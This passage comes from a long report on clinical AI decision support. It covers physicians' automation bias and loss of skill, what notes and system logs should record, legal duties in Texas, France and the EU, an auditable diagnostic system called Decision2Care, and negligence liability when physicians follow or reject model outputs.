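*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone, which may explain the mixed results. For example, a physician can check whether a patient has a fever more easily than she can check a plausible account of why a shadow on a scan is an infection and not a tumour.

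### Judging first or seeing the output first

Kempt and Nagel want the physician to reach her own diagnosis before she consults the system. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. But Chanda's physicians all answered first, and in the 48 decisions where they were right and CORA was wrong, they still abandoned the right answer 17 times.

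Ibrahim and Hudson describe a study in which highly trained pathologists, working under severe time pressure, overturned their own correct assessments after seeing wrong AI suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes another study, in which an assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases, where a second opinion is most valuable.

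Judging first may also lead physicians to dismiss good advice along with bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Late advice can still help, however, since Chanda's physicians gained almost 12 points from it.

A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in 2026 compared showing physicians the AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better in both cases than with conventional resources, but neither order clearly outperformed the AI alone. Hospitals therefore don't have good evidence that one order produces more correct diagnoses. The better argument for having doctors judge first is that a department can then compare their initial and final answers, and count how often the software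 corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

Either arrangement takes time. Consultations in the Spanish simulation took 10.7% longer with the assistant. For a doctor who sees 20 patients for 15 minutes each, that would add about half an hour to the day. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. A hospital that buys software to shorten consultations should therefore not assume that doctors will also use it carefully.

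In the sepsis case, a triage nurse could have recorded how urgent she thought the woman's condition was before seeing the score. That would take seconds, and a nurse who had written "urgent" might have questioned a low score.

### Warnings about the case at hand

The Pakistani trial showed that physicians can still follow bad advice after general training. General warnings may not prevent this either, because they don't help a doctor decide which outputs to distrust. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

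A warning about the individual case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average of three other language models' assessments. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

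The coloured light is promising because it takes almost no time to read. But the test was probably easier for the other models because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, and there was no reason for the other models to make the same errors. When a model's mistake isn't planted, perhaps because an unusual disease looks like a textbook case of a common one, models trained on similar text may make it too. The light would then be green, giving the physician one more reason to accept the wrong answer. A hospital would need to test the cues on errors that occurred naturally.

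### Physicians, models and the two together

Physicians and models together often don't outperform whichever is better alone, although they should if physicians could reliably recognise the model's errors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

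Later studies found larger benefits from AI assistance, but the model alone usually did at least as well as clinicians using it. Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who read its reasoning. *AI Consilium* cites a review in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic outcomes, though the results varied widely and publication bias was a serious concern.

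The disagreements and initial physician errors reported by Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so it was right in 87.5%. Physicians who used their own judgment with CORA's help were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

The physicians were also poor at catching CORA's mistakes. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, they were initially right 48 times (52%), but only 31 times (34%) after seeing its answer. In the other 644, their accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. Because CORA was usually right, their overall accuracy improved.

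If the physicians had resolved every disagreement with CORA correctly, 94% of their final answers would have been right. In the remaining 44 decisions, both they and CORA were wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only about 27 decisions.

Better models change this balance. CORA scored 93.0% when it ran on GPT-5 instead of the weaker model the physicians used, on the much larger set of questions from which Chanda and colleagues drew theirs. A physician using the stronger version would see fewer wrong answers, but she would also have less to add on questions of this kind and less practice in recognising the errors that remained.

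### Loss of skill

Doctors who use a model regularly may also become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Beforehand, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 22.4%.

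The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use or avoid AI, so another change between the periods, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered the detection rate. The periods were only a few months long, and the study can't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice. They may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the system was off, which would call for a different remedy.

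The doctors in that study had learned to find polyps before they used AI. Trainees who start with AI may never acquire the skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites work on office tasks in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt they understood a subject well, although they had learned the least. If the same happens in medicine, junior doctors could feel confident reviewing AI outputs that they can't assess.

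Loss of skill matters less if a well-tested system is always available and outperforms doctors. But it makes doctors less able to catch the system's errors, and a hospital that relies on them to do so would have to test periodically whether they still can.

### What written cases leave out

Most of these experiments used written or simulated cases, so physicians may be better or worse at noticing errors in practice.

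The planted errors were unusually common. Some of the Pakistani physicians received recommendations that were wrong half the time, and 12 of 40 were wrong in the main part of the mammography experiment. A doctor whose software is wrong once in 50 cases might trust it more and miss a larger share of its errors, but she would see far fewer of them. An experiment's miss rate therefore can't simply be applied to her patients.

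Participants also couldn't do much of what doctors normally do when they are unsure, such as order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again the next day. A wrong first diagnosis therefore counted as a final error. On the other hand, participants knew researchers were assessing them, and the Pakistani physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, with no other patients waiting.

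In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again with AI on the same day. They would probably have improved a little just by thinking about each case twice, so the AI's contribution is hard to isolate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 breast-imaging residents on written descriptions of scans. More senior residents were much less susceptible to automation bias, but the sample was small, and residents who resist a wrong risk estimate when the findings are described to them might not do so when they have to find them in an image.

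For the own-judgment view, the most important thing missing from the trials is knowledge that the physician has and the model lacks. In a written case, both usually have the same facts. The trials show that physicians often judge those shared facts less well than the model does, but they provide little evidence about how much physicians add when they have examined the patient.

None of these experiments measured harm to patients. To measure it, researchers would have to follow real patients in departments that introduced the software in different ways. They couldn't ethically plant errors in those patients' care, but they could look for errors that occurred naturally and find out whether anyone caught them.

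### What a signature is worth

The physician's signature, which hospitals and vendors often cite as proof that a person checked the output, is evidence of a check only if she would have been much less likely to sign if the output had been wrong. The experiment with radiologists gives an idea of how much this varies.

Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. If its users behave roughly like the radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning, they accept 92% of its correct diagnoses and 30% of its incorrect ones, and the diagnoses they sign are right about 92% of the time. If they behave more like the radiologists who saw a list, they accept 85% of the correct diagnoses and 70% of the incorrect ones, and the diagnoses they sign are right about 83% of the time, barely more often than the model's own.

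A hospital can't learn whether its clinicians notice a model's errors by asking them. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of general practice trainees in Germany, one trainee said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer, and most participants insisted that the decision remained theirs. But three acknowledged a case in which an output had come close to strongly influencing them, and there may have been other cases that nobody noticed.

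*From model failure to system harm* cites an argument that a clinician's presence is meaningful oversight only if she has the knowledge to assess the output, enough mental room to think about it, the authority to reject it and a real opportunity to intervene. The experiments suggest that she should also have a source of information besides the output and the reasons given with it. A physician who signs 60 reports an hour from the model's summary meets few of these conditions. One who has examined the patient, formed a view and opened the relevant test results meets most of them, even if she always agrees with the model.

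Hospitals could measure the rest by including cases with known wrong outputs in training sessions and counting how many of those outputs clinicians reject. This would still miss errors in outputs that nobody has to sign, such as the low score in the sepsis case.

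## What the medical record must contain

A signature alone doesn't show whether a physician checked an output or clicked past it. To find out, a reviewer needs to know what the software received and displayed, and what the physician found, thought and did. This information belongs in two records. The physician's note in the patient's chart gives her reasons. The system log, which the software or the hospital's computers keep automatically, records what the model received and returned.

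### The note and the log

A physician can't reliably record a model's inputs, because she rarely sees all of them and they keep changing. The first Epic sepsis model recalculated scores every 15 minutes, so "low score" in a note from 19:40 could refer to any of several scores. If a blood result arrives at 20:05, a colleague who opens the chart the next day may assume that the score in the note reflected it. Software can save the inputs as they were at the time, but the record will show why the physician disregarded an output only if she writes down the reason.

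The table lists what each record should contain. In the last column, "law" means at least one jurisdiction requires the item, "guidance" means a professional body or insurers ask for it, and "proposal" means it is good practice that no law or guidance discussed below requires.

| Item | Physician's note | System log | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Name of the tool | Exact version, settings and alert threshold | Guidance: record the use of AI. Proposal: record the version |
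| Inputs | Any that are missing, old or misleading | Every value the model received, with its date | Law in France: give physicians access to the patient's data. Proposal: keep a full copy |
| Output as shown | The result, in the tool's own words | The whole screen, including warnings | Law in France: give physicians access to the results. Proposal: keep the whole screen |
| Time | When she examined the patient and wrote the note | When the output appeared and when someone opened it | Guidance: date the note. Law in the EU, once it applies: log events automatically |
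| Her own assessment | Findings, likely diagnosis, alternatives | Her first answer, if she enters one before seeing the output | Guidance: write it down. Proposal: save it before the output appears |
| Whether she followed the output | Yes, no or in part | The orders she placed afterwards | Guidance |
| Why | One or two reasons that concern this patient | Nothing | Guidance |
| Text drafted by software | Her corrected version | The original draft | Law in Texas: review it. Proposal: keep the draft |
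| What the patient heard | That software contributed, and how | Nothing | Law in Texas and France: tell the patient. Guidance: write down what you told her |

The log must include the model version because an update can change what a given score means. Investigators also need both the version and the inputs to rerun the model with one input changed.

### What the law requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows a health care practitioner to use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if she acts within the scope of her licence, no other law forbids the use, and she reviews all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. She must also tell her patients that she uses AI. A negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 and a knowing one up to $25,000, and regulators can suspend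 or revoke the licence of someone who violates the law three or more times.

The original bill in the Texas Legislature was stricter. It would have required practitioners to make sure that all information from the AI was accurate for the patient before entering it in the record. The enacted version leaves the standard of review to the medical board.

A physician can comply with the new duties and still leave a record nearly useless to a reviewer. She could read through a summary the software drafted, tell the patient she uses AI, and write "AI score reviewed". The statute does not itself require her to write down whether she followed a recommendation, or why. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the statute also doesn't specify how to tell patients. The statute might not cover the sepsis case, because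 the score set the woman's place in the queue before any practitioner had used it to diagnose her.

In France, a 2021 bioethics law added Article L4001-3 to the Public Health Code. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, a professional who decides to use a medical device containing AI must inform the patient. The professional must have access to the patient's data and the results, and the manufacturer must be able to explain how the machine reaches its decisions. *Amendement No 1042* (Berta, 2021), which deputies adopted while drafting the article, limits the duty to devices that learned from massive data and requires that the patient be told, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation.

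The right of access is the most useful part for a physician writing a note, because it lets her check which kidney test or blood pressure reading the software used. But she can do this only if someone has kept the data. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, proposed that the software's actions and data be traceable and that the health minister set how long hospitals must keep them, so that the device would not work as a "black box". That proposal doesn't appear to be in the enacted article.

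Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Many medical devices will fall under this rule, since those that need assessment by an independent certification body count as high-risk, as a presentation by the French device makers' association Snitem (2025) notes. The Digital Omnibus postponed this and other duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

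Article 12 does not specify what a medical log must contain. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A hospital could therefore argue that it complies if its log shows that the triage tool ran at 19:12 but omits the pulse and blood pressure the tool received.

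The six-month minimum storage period for logs is also short. A French patient generally has ten years from the time her condition stabilises to claim against a health professional. If she complains after two years, the hospital will still have the physician's note but may have deleted the log, so nobody could check what the note refers to. A hospital that relies on these tools should keep the logs for as long as it keeps the notes.

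### What professional bodies and insurers ask for

The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, which its delegates adopted in November 2024, goes further than the Texas law. It calls for the medical record to document any use of AI that directly affects patient care, access to care, medical decisions or the record itself. Software should not create records on a physician's behalf without her consent and final review. When AI affects a decision at the point of care, patients should be able to ask for an additional review by a licensed clinician.

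The AMA distinguishes telling patients about AI from asking for their informed consent. Some of its members worried that disclosure would mean more forms and damage patients' trust. The AMA replies that it wants patients to get short, targeted information about tools that directly affect decisions, without the paperwork of a consent procedure. It also expects records to protect physicians by making it easier to trace a bad outcome to a faulty tool, whereas claiming not to have understood the tool will probably weaken a physician's defence.

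The policy doesn't specify what to write in the record. "AI used" would arguably document the use, but it would be no more informative than "AI score reviewed". The AMA also wants documentation to add to physicians' knowledge without adding to their administrative work, which will be hard unless software does most of the recording.

The British guidance is older and more specific about reasoning, but doctors have to apply it to AI themselves. Under the GMC's *Good medical practice*, doctors should keep clear records, written at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. The records should usually include the relevant findings, the information shared with the patient, who made the record and when, and the decisions, including decisions to take no action. Letting a patient wait because of a low score is a decision to take no action. Medical Protection also advises doctors to write down the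 differential diagnosis and relevant negatives. Together, these two sources cover most of the physician's side of the table.

In South Africa, Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim* describes what malpractice insurers expect. When the software suggests one course and the physician prefers another, her notes should explain why she agreed or disagreed and what she did next. It also advises her to complete the examination and standard tests before consulting the software. Although this is an industry article rather than a regulator's rule, its advice comes closest to covering the reasons a reviewer would need.

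### Two notes for the sepsis case

Suppose the physician on duty is asked to look at the 58-year-old woman whom the triage system has rated low-risk. He might write:

> 19:40. AI sepsis score reviewed. Low risk. Await senior review.

Another physician can't tell from this note whether he saw the patient or only looked at the screen, which score he meant, or what he thought of her confusion. The next table shows a note that a colleague could audit, with invented readings and an explanation beside each line.

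| Line of the note | What another physician can do with it |
|---|---|
| 19:50. I examined her at 19:35. | Confirm that he saw the patient, and compare the times with the log |
| Lethargic, gives the wrong month. Her daughter says she was fine yesterday, so the confusion is new. | Repeat the question, and ask the daughter again |
| Pulse 84, blood pressure 106/64, breathing rate 20, temperature 38.2, oxygen 95% on air. NEWS2 is 6, or 3 without the confusion. | Recalculate the total, and see that the need for an urgent review depends on whether the confusion is new |
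| She takes a beta-blocker, so I don't find the pulse reassuring. | Check the prescription, and judge the argument without knowing how the model works |
| Before opening the score I thought sepsis likely, source unclear. Stroke less likely: no weakness, speech normal. Blood sugar normal. | See which alternatives he considered and which signs he looked for, and check in the log when he opened the score |
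| Triage tool, version 4.2, 19:12: "low risk". The screen doesn't show whether it allows for beta-blockers. | Find the right entry in the log, and learn what he didn't know |
| I'm not following it, because the confusion is new and the pulse is unreliable. | Say exactly which reason he or she disputes |
| Senior doctor called at 19:45, now on her way. Blood cultures and lactate sent. Starting antibiotics. | Compare the plan with the reasons, and the times with what happened |
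| I told her and her daughter that software had rated her low-risk and why I disagree. | Continue the conversation without contradicting him |

The longer note also describes better care, but a physician can write an equally auditable note for a decision that turns out badly. Suppose the daughter had told him that her mother was always a little confused. He might have written, "I'm following the score for now. The daughter reports no change in the confusion. I will examine her again at 20:20." If the woman then collapsed at 21:00, a reviewer could check whether the daughter was right and whether he went back at 20:20. With the short note, the reviewer could check only the score.

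Writing the longer note might also have changed the decision, because he would have had to ask someone whether the confusion was new. This is perhaps the best reason to expect good notes to help, although none of the laws and guidance above is backed by a trial showing that they do.

If no physician had seen the patient before she deteriorated, there would be no physician's note to compare with the log. The log would show which score put her behind the other patients, and the hospital, not the physician, would have to explain why a low score was enough to make her wait.

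### Clicks that physicians fear will count against them

Some physicians worry that using an AI tool will create evidence against them. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians, from first-year residents to experienced clinicians. They asked each physician to imagine using an AI tool to choose a drug and a dose, and showed them a picture of an electronic health record with AI recommendations, explanations and feedback buttons. The buttons did not work, and the physicians described what they would expect to happen.

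The physicians' worries came from the safety warnings they already see when they prescribe certain dangerous drugs. They have to click to confirm that they have considered the risks, and the system stores the click in the medical record. They wondered whether opening an AI recommendation would also count as accepting responsibility for it, and whether a lawyer could use a feedback box they had ticked. One physician would give the tool only the text of the medical notes as feedback. Another, who feared becoming liable for undetected errors in the system, would email the medical director instead of using the feedback button.

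The earlier paper *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) describes this fear in more detail. One physician imagined recording that she had rejected a recommendation because it conflicted with guidelines, and then having to tell a lawyer which guidelines she meant and how well she knew them. Most of the ten physicians in the study would disregard the tool completely when it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to liability. The paper seems to draw on the same interviews as the later one, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

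These fears could harm patients. If physicians avoid the feedback button, developers will receive fewer of the error reports they rely on. Physicians who ignore every recommendation they disagree with also lose the chance to have their own mistakes corrected.

Almost all the physicians in the study by Mansi and colleagues preferred to protect themselves by consulting a specialist or pharmacist about the recommendation and recording that person's advice, even if they already agreed with the tool. A colleague who reviews the patient's facts independently can add evidence. But a call made just to have a name in the notes takes up two people's time and may not protect the physician. One participant had testified in a malpractice case in which a physician consulted a colleague, departed from the guidelines and was still liable for the patient's injury.

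Another participant would have preferred not to tell patients about the tool, for fear of seeming no better than the computer. Texas law requires physicians who use AI for a diagnosis to tell the patient.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts. It measures physicians' fears, which may differ a good deal from their actual legal risk. Hospitals could reduce the uncertainty by telling staff which clicks they store, who can see them, and whether opening an output counts as accepting it. They could also keep error reports separate from patients' charts, though they can't promise that a court will never see the reports.

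### Decision2Care, a log that reviewers can rerun

Most AI systems that work through a whole case produce a transcript of their reasoning, which may leave out what determined the decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that writes no reasoning. At each step, a model gives a probability for every option on a list, such as the possible diseases or the tests it could order. A separate program then applies fixed rules, such as carrying out the most probable action and ordering a test if the probability that the test is needed reaches 0.5.

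The log contains each question, the information available about the patient at that point, the probability of every option and the rule that the program applied. In one case, a patient who had recently had her gallbladder removed had pain in the upper abdomen. From her history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder and 0.05 to a clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see in the log the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

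Bao and Wu's team tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly. An agent that reasons in text diagnosed between 86.1% and 91.7% correctly, depending on the language model it used. Decision2Care's accuracy was 99.9% for appendicitis but 45.7% for pneumonia and 42.9% for bleeding around the brain, although the last two groups had only 21 and 7 patients.

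The system took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with more than 90 for the text-based agent. This speed helps reviewers audit a decision by removing one result and running the case again. When the researchers removed the pancreatic enzyme results from the pancreatitis cases that had them, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other kind of result from those cases made no difference. The researchers could therefore test what the diagnosis depended on without relying on the model's own explanation.

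The system also rated its confidence in each diagnosis so that it could refer doubtful cases to a clinician. It kept 269 cases and diagnosed 265 of them correctly. The other 277 cases included 67 of its 71 errors, but also 210 correct diagnoses that a clinician would have had to review.

In each of the four confident errors, the log showed that the system's confidence jumped after a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the system adopted that diagnosis without ordering a pancreatic enzyme test. When the researchers removed the misleading report and repeated the decision, the system diagnosed three of the four cases correctly.

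The log can also document treatment. For a patient with appendicitis who was allergic to a related antibiotic, the system's checks rejected two drug combinations before accepting a third, and the log shows all three. In an evaluation of correctly diagnosed patients with seven of the diseases, 88.2% of the system's drug decisions were rated as following guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the hospital's first-day care. In 72 selected cases, the system also predicted death about as well as three intensive care doctors, although it had read only about half of the records they received.

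All of these tests were retrospective. They used the records of patients whom doctors had already treated, so the system could retrieve only results those doctors had obtained. The researchers marked its answers against the hospital's recorded diagnosis, which wasn't always a fair test. In one of the four confident errors, the system diagnosed the internal bleeding that a scan showed after an operation, but the hospital had recorded the gallbladder disease that led to the operation.

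The researchers also knew the recorded diagnosis when they traced the errors. A clinician on duty has to decide, without knowing the diagnosis, whether a scan that caused a jump in confidence was misleading or informative. Most such jumps in the study were towards the right answer. Bao and colleagues did not test whether clinicians who read the log catch more errors or whether their patients do better, and they call for prospective studies.

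The decision model is still opaque. A reviewer can see that a scan raised the probability of a clot, but not how the model turned the words of the scan report into that number. A disease that isn't on the list of options can appear only as "other". The model also answered an average of 233 questions per case, which no physician will read during a shift. Such a log is mainly useful for investigating a case after something has gone wrong, so the physician still needs a short note for the colleague who takes over that night.

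### Notes that nobody reads

If a hospital requires a statement about AI in every note, staff will probably create a template, such as "I reviewed the AI output and exercised independent judgment." Careful and careless physicians will then have the same sentence in their notes, so a reviewer can't use it to tell them apart. The added text also makes notes longer, and the next doctor may miss important information, such as a line about a beta-blocker.

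Longer notes also take time. A physician who sees 20 patients a day and spends two minutes per patient explaining how she used a tool loses 40 minutes. If the log automatically records the version, inputs and output, and she adds one 15-second sentence per patient, she loses five. She can save the full explanation for cases where the output conflicts with her findings or where a mistake would be hard to reverse. Ibrahim and Hudson's approach of demanding more explanation where the risk is higher suits notes better than models, because a physician can write more for one patient, but a hospital can't redesign the model for each case.

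### Recording agreement

The Bizcommunity article is inconsistent about whether physicians should explain why they agree with the AI. Under its main text, they should give reasons whether they agree or disagree, but its closing list mentions only disagreement. Disagreement seems to need more explanation, since a reviewer will want to know why the physician rejected advice that might have been right. It is also rarer, so explaining it adds less work.

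But a rule that requires documentation only when physicians disagree with the software rewards them for going along with it. If overriding a score takes two minutes of typing and accepting it takes none, a tired physician has a reason to accept it that has nothing to do with the patient. The harm in the sepsis case came from following a score, and such a rule would not have required anyone to document that decision.

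Hospitals also need records of the cases where physicians agree with the model, to find out what the physicians contribute. A log can show that a physician followed the model's recommendation, but not whether she would have made the same decision without it. Recording her assessment before she sees the model's output would show this, and it would take less time than having her justify every agreement in writing.

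Explaining every accepted low score would be impractical. At Michigan, the first Epic model did not flag 82% of hospital stays, so staff would have written mostly about patients nobody suspected of having sepsis. A workable rule would require a reason when a physician accepts an output that leads to less care than her own findings suggest. For example, she would write a sentence explaining why she accepted a low score for a patient with new confusion, but not for one with a sprained ankle.

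### Reasons written afterwards

A physician who writes her note after the patient has collapsed already knows the outcome. She may honestly remember being more worried than she was, or leave out a doubt that now looks foolish. Emergency staff often have to treat first and write later, so a late note isn't suspicious in itself, but it is weaker evidence of what the physician thought at the time. She can reduce the problem by typing a few words when she decides, such as "new confusion, on beta-blocker, calling senior", and adding a fuller entry later, marked with the time she writes it.

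The log can confirm or contradict parts of a clinician's account. If she writes that she suspected sepsis before she opened the score, the log may show that she opened it six minutes before she examined the patient. The log can't show what she was thinking. A first assessment that she saved before the score appeared would be much stronger evidence than her later statement that she suspected sepsis first.

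A newer problem is that software may write the reasons. Suppose an AI assistant drafts the sentence "Sepsis considered and thought unlikely given normal pulse", and the physician reads it, finds the pulse correct and signs. She has reviewed the record, as Texas requires, and given the final review that the AMA wants. Yet she may never have considered sepsis. A colleague who reads the note will think a doctor considered sepsis and rejected it, and may be slower to raise it again.

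Software can safely fill in the times, readings and prescriptions, but the physician should write the sentences about her reasoning herself. Checking the facts in a software-written draft is not a substitute. If the log keeps the original draft, a reviewer can at least see which words she added.

### Whether a fuller record helps the patient's lawyer

The physicians who feared that their clicks could be used against them have a point. If the physician on duty had written "new confusion" and let the woman wait, his note would prove that he knew about a warning sign, while the short note would leave it unclear whether he knew. A long list of reasons can also invite questions about whatever it omits.

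Leaving the reasons out of the record is a poor defence, however, because the log may exist anyway. If the woman's lawyer obtains the score, the time someone opened it and the time of her collapse, the physician will have to explain the hours between from memory. A written note would help him if he had good reasons, and would help the woman establish what happened if he had none. The hospital needs the same information to meet its duty of candour.

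A physician can still protect herself by recording specific facts that she can support, such as "I disagree with the score because she takes a beta-blocker and became confused today." If she writes "The score conflicts with guidelines," she needs to know which ones, and that is what the physician in the 2025 interviews was afraid of having to explain.

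## How courts and medical boards judge following or rejecting the model

A patient who sues her physician for negligence has to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused her injury. Judges have applied these rules to drugs and scans for decades, but hardly ever to a physician who followed or rejected an AI model. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) states that few cases about harm from AI have yet reached the courts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) defends its use of an experiment partly because there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. The Alabama decision of 2023 depended on a developer's licence. Lawyers therefore have to use the general tests, professional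 guidance and experiments with mock jurors to predict how courts will rule.

### Is "the validated model said so" a defence?

Under the traditional American test, a physician must use the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have, so the jury asks what is customary. Some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, which lets a jury find that a common practice was careless. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that under either test, jurors often have to choose between expert witnesses who disagree.

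Under the customary test, a physician would need an expert to testify that physicians commonly rely on that kind of output for that kind of decision. Proving that the model was accurate wouldn't be enough. Wide adoption of the software would be weaker evidence than such testimony. Hundreds of hospitals bought the first Epic sepsis model, but that doesn't show that their doctors relied on low scores to decide which patients could wait. Validation counts for more under the reasonable-physician test, because it is a reason to trust the output whether or not other physicians already do. The jury would still consider what else she knew about the patient.

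English law starts from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam suffered fractures when his doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Four decades later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. According to Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*, a court applying both cases to AI would ask whether responsible doctors would have relied on the output and whether relying on it was logical.

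A model isn't a body of medical opinion, however well its developers have tested it, so the physician on duty in the sepsis case would need to find responsible doctors who would also have let this woman wait. Those doctors would have to defend their reasoning. They would struggle to explain why the score reassured them if the hospital's system performed like the first Epic model at Michigan, whose low scores were almost uninformative. If it performed like the much better second version at MetroHealth, relying on it would be logical for many patients, but the doctors would still have to explain why it was enough for a newly confused woman on a beta-blocker.

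English law allows an inexperienced doctor to meet the standard of care by asking someone senior for help. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery and asked a registrar to check it. The registrar missed the mistake, and the Court of Appeal found him negligent but not the junior doctor. A physician who consults a model, even a good one, can't pass responsibility to it in this way, because nobody can sue it. The baby's family could hold the registrar's employer liable for his mistake, whereas AI has no legal personality, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out.

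### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

The legal tests compare a physician's decision with what a careful physician would have done with the information available at the time. Whether the model's output was right often becomes clear only later, so a physician's care can't be judged by whether the decision turned out to be right.

| | Physician followed the output | Physician rejected the output |
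|---|---|---|
| Output was right | Usually no harm, so no claim | The patient says that the physician ignored a correct warning |
| Output was wrong | The patient says that a careful physician would have noticed | Usually no harm, unless the physician's own answer was also wrong |

When a physician follows a correct output, the patient normally gets the right care. If the treatment fails anyway, the patient would have difficulty showing that the physician's choice was careless. A physician who clicked "accept" without reading anything would also escape a negligence claim if no harm followed, but a medical board might still find fault with the physician.

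In the sepsis case, staff followed a wrong output. According to Clyde & Co, if a clinician was reasonable to use the AI, the defence will argue that there was no breach and the claim fails. The patient may then have to pursue the developer or supplier. So the claim against the physician depends on whether he had reason to doubt the score. If he had examined her, confirmed with her daughter that the confusion was long-standing and checked on her again, a court might well excuse him. If he had seen new confusion and relied on the score anyway, the hospital's validation study would be a weak defence.

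A physician who rejects a correct output may still have a defence. Suppose software correctly marks a bleed on a brain scan, but the radiologist attributes the bright area to the patient having moved. She has a defence if the scan shows the kind of streaks that movement causes and other radiologists would have read it the same way. If she dismissed the mark because she believed the software always raises false alarms, she needs evidence that it does and a reason to think this was another one.

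Rejecting a wrong output usually protects the patient, but the physician can still make a different mistake. Suppose a model suggests pneumonia and the physician diagnoses heart failure, but the patient has a blood clot in the lungs. The physician was right to reject pneumonia, but must still defend the diagnosis of heart failure and the failure to look for a clot.

### Proving that the decision caused the harm

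A careless decision doesn't make a physician liable unless it caused an injury. In England, the patient must show that proper care would probably have prevented the injury.

Suppose a patient with sepsis waits three hours for treatment because of a low score, and dies. Assume that her risk of death would have been 20% with prompt treatment, and that each hour of delay raises the risk by 4% of its previous value, in line with the sepsis research mentioned earlier. After three hours her risk is 0.20 × 1.04³, or about 22.5%. Of every nine such patients who die after a delay, about eight would have died anyway. On these figures the delay probably didn't cause her death, so her family would lose. An expert witness would use her blood results and the time she deteriorated instead of an average, and might reach a very different figure.

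Courts sometimes accept that a breach made a "material contribution" to the damage, even when the claimant can't show that she would otherwise have escaped it. Clyde & Co report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach can't apply to AI. They add that a patient who says the physician should have used a model, or used it properly, may have to show what it would have produced. She can't do that if the developer has since replaced that version and nobody kept the inputs.

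### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement

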